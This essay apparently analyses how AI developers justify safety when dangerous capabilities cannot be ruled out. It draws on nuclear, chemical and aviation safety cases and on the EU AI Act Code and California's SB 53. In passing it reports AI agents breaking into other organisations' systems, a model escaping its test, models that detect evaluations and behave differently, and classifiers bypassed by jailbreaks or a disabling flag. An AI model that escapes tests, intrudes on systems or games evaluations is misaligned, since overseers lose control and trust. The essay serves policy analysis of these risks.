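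ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the licence requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a security review by Z.ai. That could keep safeguards in place on commercial services, but it will not bind someone who ignores the licence. The size of the model is also an obstacle. Cornelißen describes the hardware requirement, a minimum of 217 GB, as brutal. It will stop many amateurs from running the model at home, though they may be able to use a modified copy that someone else hosts.

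Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then customers used it through Z.ai's service, and finally Z.ai released the weights. During the first two stages, a developer can still collect logs, fix problems and change its mind. How much staged release adds to the safety argument depends on whether the developer has decided in advance which findings would make it withhold the weights.

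Besides staged release, their framework recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and treats tests of maliciously modified versions as a necessary step before release. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risks from both the original and its modified versions are acceptable. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should offer the model through a service or to approved users while it decides whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues offer no equivalent remedy for a model that proves too dangerous after publication, and write that everyone other than the developer must then respond.

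## How industries that assume the hazard is present justify safety

A company can do little about a dangerous model once it has published it, but if it keeps the model on its own servers, its position is closer to a nuclear operator's. The operator cannot claim that the reactor contains nothing dangerous, so it has to show that the danger stays contained. Nuclear, chemical and aviation companies have argued this way for decades. AI developers borrowed the safety case from them, but at first used it mostly to argue that the hazard was absent.

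### Nuclear sites and the duty to keep reducing risk

In Britain, nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. Inspectors judge these cases using principles that ONR is revising. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), sorts risks into three bands.

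| Risk per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents at a site whose radiation eventually kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the everyday name for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The operator may leave out a possible improvement only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An operator that meets every numerical limit can therefore still break the law by leaving out a cheap improvement.

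ALARP would suit AI developers in one respect, because it does not require a precise estimate of risk. Even if a developer's estimates are too rough to show whether the risk is below its threshold, an inspector applying ALARP could ask what else the developer might do to reduce the risk and why it had not done so. For example, under almost any estimate of the risk, ALARP would require a cheap check that the filters are on for every route to the model.

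The upper limit on risk still applies alongside ALARP. Under ONR's draft, a plant above that limit may keep running only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant down. An AI developer that cannot estimate its risk cannot show that the risk is below such a limit. When the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, the draft lets inspectors focus on the hazard instead of the risk estimate.

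Under the draft, an operator also cannot justify a dangerous period only by pointing out that it is short or by averaging the extra risk over a longer period. In the earlier invented example of 100 attacks a year, a month without working safeguards added only 0.06 successes to the year's total, but the risk during that month was more than three times its normal level. By ONR's standard, the developer would have to justify that month separately and say what other protection it would use in the meantime.

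British officials still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and that an expert panel on tolerable risk was due to report by June 2026. ONR (2026) was still waiting for the findings in late July, according to its consultation document. AI developers who set their own thresholds make a similar decision about tolerable risk, but they make it for people who have not been consulted.

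### Chemical sites and the amount they hold

Large chemical sites in Europe are regulated under the Seveso Directive, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. Britain's version is the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. An operator's duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance the site holds, however unlikely an accident is. An operator with 25 tonnes of chlorine, for instance, must send the authorities a safety report demonstrating that it has taken all measures necessary to prevent a major accident and to limit the harm if one happens. If those measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must stop the site from operating.

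The quantity of chlorine plays the same role as a capability threshold in AI, but chlorine is easy to weigh. An operator with 30 tonnes cannot argue that the measurement was ambiguous, whereas an AI developer can spend months working out whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Operators can also make a site safer by holding less of the substance. Under ONR's draft, a design is "inherently safe" if it eliminates the hazard instead of controlling it, and operators should aim for this before they rely on safety systems. The inability argument is the AI equivalent. These industries still use that kind of argument wherever they can remove part of the hazard, and they add barriers for whatever is left. An AI developer tries to remove part of the hazard by filtering biology out of the training data.

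### Barriers that fail together

Nuclear engineers call the use of several barriers "defence in depth". ONR's draft describes five levels: conservative design that prevents faults, controls that catch abnormal operation, safety systems that stop a fault from becoming an accident, measures to manage a severe accident, and emergency services on and off the site. For AI, blocking a harmful request belongs to the early levels. The last level would include what hospitals or software companies do once misuse has begun, which a developer cannot arrange alone.

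Suppose a plant has three barriers and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together $0.1^3$ of the time, or one time in 1,000. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three at once, such as a fire. That cause accounts for a failure rate of 0.01. The remaining failures, 0.09 for each barrier, are still independent, so the chance that all three fail together is about

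$$0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107$$

or one in 93. The shared cause produces more than nine tenths of these failures. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about one in 99, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would improve it to about one in 171. The draft makes the same point about safety systems that contain several copies of the same equipment: common-cause failure limits their reliability, not the number of copies. It therefore asks for equipment of different designs, kept physically apart.

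Refusal training, a classifier and a monitor are unlikely to be three independent barriers if an AI developer builds them all on similar language models. Such models have learned from much of the same text and may misread the same disguised request. One switch can also control several safeguards, as it did for the classifiers and their logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Even barriers built by separate teams tend to fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, given in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability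 for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

This effect can be large. Suppose that one harmful request in ten is unusually well disguised, and that each of three safeguards misses 91 per cent of those requests and 1 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the safeguards fail independently within each kind of request. Each safeguard then misses 10 per cent of harmful requests overall, as before. Yet about 7.5 per cent, or one in 13, get past all three, because all three are bad at catching the well-disguised ones. An attacker who learns to write only well-disguised requests gets past all three about 75 per cent of the time.

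Safeguards that differ in kind should do better than safeguards of the same kind. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA checks the sequence, so a cleverly worded prompt does not help an attacker get past it. Different designs are worth using even when their failures are not fully independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that several versions of a program give some gain in reliability over one.

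AI developers also have an unexpected advantage because their safeguards fail often enough for tests to measure the failure rate. With three barriers that each miss one attack in ten, about 3 of 3,000 attacks should get through the complete system if the barriers fail independently, and about 32 if they share a tenth of their failures. Developers therefore have little excuse for multiplying separate failure rates instead of measuring the combined rate, although the measurement holds only for the kinds of attack tested.

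### One failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted requirement in civil aviation is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. If one critical system failed at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They consider the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

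Engineers can support such figures for hardware by combining the measured failure rates of its parts, if they can assume the design is sound. Software fails because of design mistakes that were there from the start, not because it wears out, and nobody can look up a rate for those mistakes.

No one can measure the failure rate by running the system, either. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the 3/n bound requires one copy to run without failure for about 340,000 years.

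Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a period without failures should lead an observer to expect. If an observer has no earlier knowledge of a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for at least another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. Anyone who is confident that it will last a million hours must have got most of that confidence from somewhere other than the test.

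Fixing mistakes as they appear does not close the gap, because the common ones appear first. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A developer that patches jailbreaks may face the same difficulty, since the remaining ones are those that testers are least likely to find.

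A good record with earlier products adds less assurance than one might expect. Suppose a company has used the same method to make $n$ products, and all of them were reliable enough. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next product a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being reliable enough too. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the next product is not reliable enough. The formula also assumes that all the products are alike, but AI developers release new models because these models can do more than the old ones.

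Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by issuing guidelines that tell companies how to develop and check critical software but set no numerical limit on the errors that remain. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice falls far short of showing that the software meets the required failure rate. Evidence of good practice would also not count as a safety case under Buhl and colleagues' definition, which requires an argument that the outcome is safe, not just that the developer followed a recognised process.

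British nuclear guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a system had to be more reliable than that, the designer had to add separate protection. An AI developer could similarly assume that no classifier is more reliable than its tests can show. But demands for higher reliability can put pressure on such limits. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that a proposed British reactor required its protection system to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for one designed 20 years earlier.

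By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and Littlewood and Strigini's doubts had shifted to whether the test equipment was correct and could recognise a wrong answer. AI evaluators have the same problem. They can run a million prompts, but the results are only as reliable as the grader, and a model that detects the test may behave differently in use. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, because software ranges from nuclear protection systems that may need only a few lines of code to enormous air traffic control systems.

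### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers sometimes justify a component by its service record. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows them to call it "proven in use", but only under conditions such as these:

- The component has a clearly restricted and specified function.
- The record comes from the same version of the component.
- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough that the engineers can explain why any differences do not matter.
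- The component has run for long enough to support the failure rate claimed.
- Users had a reliable way to detect and report dangerous failures.

A popular AI model easily meets the fourth condition. If every harmful exchange would have been detected and none was, the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms would put the rate of harmful exchanges below about one in 44 million, by the 3/n bound. But logging was off, so the fifth condition failed and the bound doesn't apply.

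The other conditions are just as hard to meet for AI. A general-purpose model has no restricted function, and a new model is not the same version as the old one. Even if the model stays the same, its users change, and an attacker may try something that millions of ordinary users never would. A developer could make a better claim for a narrow component, such as a classifier that stays unchanged when the main model is replaced. The developer would still have to consider whether the new model can produce harmful answers in forms the classifier has never processed.

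Even supporters of IEC 61508 cannot rely on it to justify extreme reliability claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing but states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about how reliable a system was if it had been built using the recommended practices.

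### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years before the fire. Haddon-Cave found that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

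BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", yet the project went ahead as though the work were complete. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, and neither the Ministry of Defence nor its independent adviser, QinetiQ, stopped them.

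Thirty years of flying provided evidence about common failures but little about a rare combination of a fuel leak and a hot pipe. Some of those years also came before engineers modified the aircraft for mid-air refuelling. An AI developer that cites months of use without a catastrophe can make the same two mistakes, because its record is poor evidence about rare events and may come from an earlier model.

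Feakins and two co-authors warn AI developers about the same failure, which they call "paper safety". Nuclear regulators have not eliminated it either. The 2025 government review called for operators to use safety cases themselves instead of producing them as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". In June 2026, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* announced new guidance meant to make safety cases a practical tool again. A longer AI safety case is therefore not necessarily better. Reviewers would learn more by asking whether the people who run the safeguards use the case, and whether it has ever changed a decision.

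### When the hazard includes an attacker

The figures for nuclear accidents do not cover sabotage, which ONR addresses in separate security principles. Attacks do not occur at a steady rate, as pump failures do, because attackers look for the weakest barrier and choose when to act. A history of few attacks is therefore a poor guide to future attacks.

Nuclear security planners start from an assumed attacker, which they call a "design basis threat". It specifies how many people might attack, what weapons and skills they would have, and whether someone inside would help. The planners design defences to withstand that attacker and test them with mock raids. In the United States, the nuclear regulator has required these exercises at every nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Planners can then claim that the site can withstand the specified attacker without claiming that an attack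 is improbable.

The example safety case for AI safeguards has the same structure, with a novice as the assumed attacker and red-teamers carrying out the mock attack. For misuse, nuclear security is a closer match than reactor accidents or aircraft failures. But governments usually decide what threat a nuclear site must withstand, using secret intelligence about real groups, while AI developers mostly choose the attacker themselves and can choose a weak one. AI safeguards are also easier to attack. A raid on a power station is expensive, and the raiders may get only one attempt, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak can make thousands of attempts from home and publish the one that works.

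### What AI developers can borrow

Older industries rely heavily on physics. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 10, so engineers can build in a margin and test the bridge at a higher load than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs that may not look extreme. A model that refuses a blunt request for a weapon may answer a politely rephrased one. Passing a harder test is still some evidence that a model will pass easier ones, but it does not guarantee that.

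These industries also change their designs slowly and keep records of how often parts fail. AI developers replace models within months, and their failure data go out of date as attackers learn. ONR can refuse a licence, whereas an AI developer often writes and judges its own safety argument, then acts on it. Numerical limits, such as a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, are therefore among the hardest things to transfer, and an AI developer that adopted one now could not honestly claim to have met it.

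In its draft, ONR expects a safety case at every stage of a plant's life, a practice that does not depend on physics or long records. In early design, the case may consist mostly of intentions and claims. An AI developer that started this early, as Feakins and co-authors urge, would have to say before training which evidence would justify release. A bad result would be easier to act on at that point.

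The draft's rules for safety systems would be easy to adopt, and they closely fit the worst published failure of AI safeguards. Under them, operators must control who can take a safety system out of service and for how long. Operators should not be able to change its configuration easily except under strict administrative control, and staff must receive direct confirmation that the system has worked when needed. For example, a rule could have made a flag like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms expire after a day unless a named person renewed it, and this would have required no estimate of how many people want to build a weapon.

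Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping each new design close to one that people already trust, so that more of the old evidence still applies. An AI developer could do this by releasing smaller improvements and waiting for a track record to build up after each. However, it would lose some of the competitive advantage that it trains new models to gain.

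## What the law requires when a dangerous capability cannot be excluded

Unlike a British nuclear operator, which needs a licence, an AI developer does not need permission to release a model in the European Union or California. If tests can neither show nor exclude a dangerous capability, the EU still requires the developer to judge the risk acceptable and give a regulator its reasons. California requires a large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, so the developer's obligations in that case depend on its own policy.

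### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models.

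Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The article does not set a maximum level of risk or specify what providers must do when a test is inconclusive.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of the detail with ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Signing is voluntary, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Providers must demonstrate compliance with the Act whether or not they follow the Code. Following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act, and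 a company that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

### Risk tiers and the decision to release

Measure 4.1 requires providers to define "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, much like developers' own thresholds. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached.

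The Code therefore requires an inability claim for every release, even when the model has exceeded the lower tiers. If a model reaches the provider's top tier, the provider must define a higher one. OpenAI's published policy had no level above Critical when GPT-6 Astra reached that level, so the policy alone would not meet this condition for cyber-attacks.

Providers must also set and justify acceptance criteria, the rules they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code sets no limit of its own. Under Measure 3.4, a risk estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate". Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both comply, as long as each had justified its criteria.

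The criteria must include a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The danger may grow, for example because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because evaluators failed to draw out the model's best performance.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The Code does not say how large the margin should be. The third kind of uncertainty covers what happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where a software flag had disabled the classifiers.

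Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. This rule applies equally to a model known to be dangerous and one that nobody can assess with confidence. One of the Code's opening recitals supports this reading by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully.

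This puts the burden on the provider, but the provider also decides whether that burden has been met. The Code limits this discretion mainly through its requirements for evidence. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers they are worried about. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more a release depends on it. Appendix 3.5 requires testing by independent external evaluators, unless the provider qualifies for the lighter route described below or cannot find anyone suitable after a proper search.

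### The model report and later monitoring

The provider sets out its reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the provider must use this report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. METR had criticised Anthropic for never saying what evidence would contradict its claims about Claude Opus 4.6, and a provider would have to identify such evidence to meet this measure properly.

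Measure 7.3 requires the provider to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues had asked companies to publish. The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. With so few samples, the AI Office could spot a badly designed test but would probably miss a rare failure, though it can ask for more.

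Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The public may therefore be using the model before any official has read the full justification. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk (Measure 10.2).

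Measure 7.6 requires providers to update a model's report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or better tools for the model. They must normally also update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

After release, Measure 3.5 requires providers to keep gathering evidence on whether the risk is still acceptable. Suggested methods include bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logs. Providers must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days, which gives them much less control than Anthropic had with its veto over METR's review of its risk report.

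Under Measure 9.3, a company has two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines run only from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that takes three months to notice a breach, as Anthropic did, can still report it on time.

### Models similar to a safe reference model

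Appendix 2 lightens the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider can then skip the outside evaluations, free access for outside evaluators and, in most cases, the six-monthly updates. It must show three things for each risk:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
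3. No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. This limits the problem of the moving baseline, because a model that took the lighter route has skipped parts of the full assessment and so cannot easily become the reference for the next model.

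Saturation weakens the second condition. Suppose the reference model scores 96 per cent on a biology benchmark and the new model scores 95. If both are at the benchmark's ceiling, the new model could be far more useful to an attacker and still score no higher. The provider would then probably need a harder test, because the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide margin for measurement error. The AI Office would have to take saturation into account, since the scores alone would seem to satisfy the rule.

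### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

In the version of the Act on the European Commission's website, *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to add safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide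 turnover, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*.

The burden therefore partly shifts from the provider to the Commission after release. Under the Code, the provider must determine that the risk is acceptable before it can proceed. Once the model is on the market, the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can ask for better safeguards, and an inconclusive test may not provide one.

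The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

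The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market. Even if the Act does not apply, both companies have signed the Code, which covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development.

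On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She described formal investigations as a possible next step, though some news outlets had already called the inquiry an investigation.

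### California's duty to follow a published policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, those whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risk from models it runs internally.

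The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before the developer has to hold back the model. It also does not set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed one.

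If the company's framework promises stronger protections whenever the company cannot rule out a capability, the law makes that promise binding. If the framework leaves the question to management's judgement, the company complies as long as management exercises that judgement. Specific promises are therefore riskier for the company, which gives it a reason to write vague ones. The company can also change a promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause development, but it would have had to explain why.

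Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The large companies must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

No developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the law protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Admitting that tests are inconclusive is therefore legally safer than claiming that they prove a model harmless. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation.

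The law also defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the EU does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if someone is injured or killed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not qualify on those grounds, though it might if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU Code explicitly lists serious cyber-attacks, whether or not anyone is hurt.

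### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have limited risk itself, though a court would have had to define "unreasonable". Later amendments appear to have removed this ban, and they brought the act much closer to California's approach of having developers publish a framework and follow it.

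Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could examine evidence that companies redact from public reports, but if they check only whether a company followed its framework, they would approve a weak framework that was faithfully applied. An annual audit could also come after the company has released several models. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent assessments before release would be effective.

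The accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The model saturates the biology tests, red-teamers rarely get past its classifiers, and nobody has found misuse during a three-month trial with selected customers. The company has signed the EU Code and wants to sell the model to the public through its own service.

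| | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | That it has good reason to consider the risk acceptable, with a safety margin | What it assessed, what it found and how it followed its framework |
| Who receives the evidence | The AI Office gets the full report | The public gets a summary |
| Effect of saturated tests | The company must justify the release in another way or hold the model back | Whatever the framework specifies |
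| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million | $1 million per violation |

In the EU, the company cannot use the saturated tests to show that the model is below the tier for helping novices. To leave a proper safety margin, it should assume that the model has reached that tier. It still needs a higher tier, perhaps for helping experts create new weapons, and evidence that the model has not reached it.

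For novices, the justification then depends on the classifiers. The company must test them thoroughly and account for jailbreaks and for mistakes that switch the classifiers off. The trial adds little evidence, because if the company would detect 10 per cent of misuse, three months without a detected case is compatible with up to about 120 cases a year. The report should also name events that would invalidate the justification, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak. If the company concludes that the risk is acceptable, it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

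In California, the company can release the same model after publicly disclosing that it cannot rule out that the model helps novices and that it is relying on its classifiers. Even if the attorney general thought this evidence weak, SB 53 sets no penalty for that. To win a case, the state would need to show that the company had broken its framework, misled the public or failed to make a required filing.

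### If the company publishes the weights

If the company instead publishes the weights, it can no longer rely on its classifiers. The EU still applies Article 55 to open-weight models with systemic risk, and Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model’s release and distribution strategy". The company therefore needs a new justification. It could show that it had filtered dangerous material out of the training data and that the model still lacked the capability after further training, but the saturated tests suggest that the model already has much of the knowledge.

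The company might argue that similar open models already exist, so the marginal risk is small. The Code allows it to consider what competing models can do, but a competitor's model can serve as a safe reference only if the company knows enough about it to assess it fully and it meets the other conditions in Appendix 2. If none of these arguments works, Measure 4.2 requires the company to keep the weights private. The timing matters more than for a hosted model, because a recall under Article 93 would not retrieve copies that people had downloaded.

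In California, publishing the weights counts as deploying the model, because the state's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. The company has the same duties as before. If its framework promises classifiers for any model that might help novices, publishing the weights would break that promise unless the company changed the framework first.

California's law also affects how the company can argue about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The company can therefore argue that an answer falls outside the definition because a textbook contains similar information, but not because another company's open model provides it.

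### Who should have to prove what

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, because it can then decide whether a model is released. Suppose a reviewer concludes from all the evidence that there is a 20 per cent chance that a release carries unacceptable risk. If the developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is acceptable, it cannot release the model. If a regulator must instead show that the risk is more likely than not to be unacceptable, the release goes ahead. As tests saturate, more models fall in the range between 5 and 50 per cent, where these two rules lead to opposite outcomes.

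One argument for putting the burden on developers is that they hold the weights, the logs and most of the test results, while outsiders often see only what the company chooses to publish. Developers also profit from the release, but many of the people who would suffer from a biological attack have never agreed to the risk. Nuclear and chemical operators carry a similar burden. Another argument is that releasing an unsafe model would probably do more harm than delaying a safe one. A regulator who thinks it is 100 times as bad, as in Kaur's example, should delay release whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds about 1 per cent.

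On the other side, no developer can prove that a very rare harm will not happen, so a strict burden of proof could become a ban on capable models, including harmless ones. Biologists and security workers would lose useful tools, and developers in other countries might release similar models anyway. Large companies can also afford long safety reports more easily than small ones. Even a long report can miss the danger, as the Nimrod's safety case did. Opponents of a strict burden would rather have regulators intervene once they have specific evidence of a problem. But regulators may get that evidence only after someone has been hurt, especially if the company controls access to the logs.

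The Code's standard, acceptable risk, is more workable than proof of safety, although it would mean more if someone other than the developer set the limit. Some facts are much easier to prove than a low risk of catastrophe. For example, a developer can show that its classifiers cover every route to the model, or measure how often its monitors catch planted misuse. The law can reasonably demand firm proof of such facts even when the overall risk remains uncertain. The burden of proof should be heavier for open weights, because their release can't be undone.

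California's SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer in one situation, when an employee responsible for safety shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law has no equivalent rule for a developer's claim that its model is safe.
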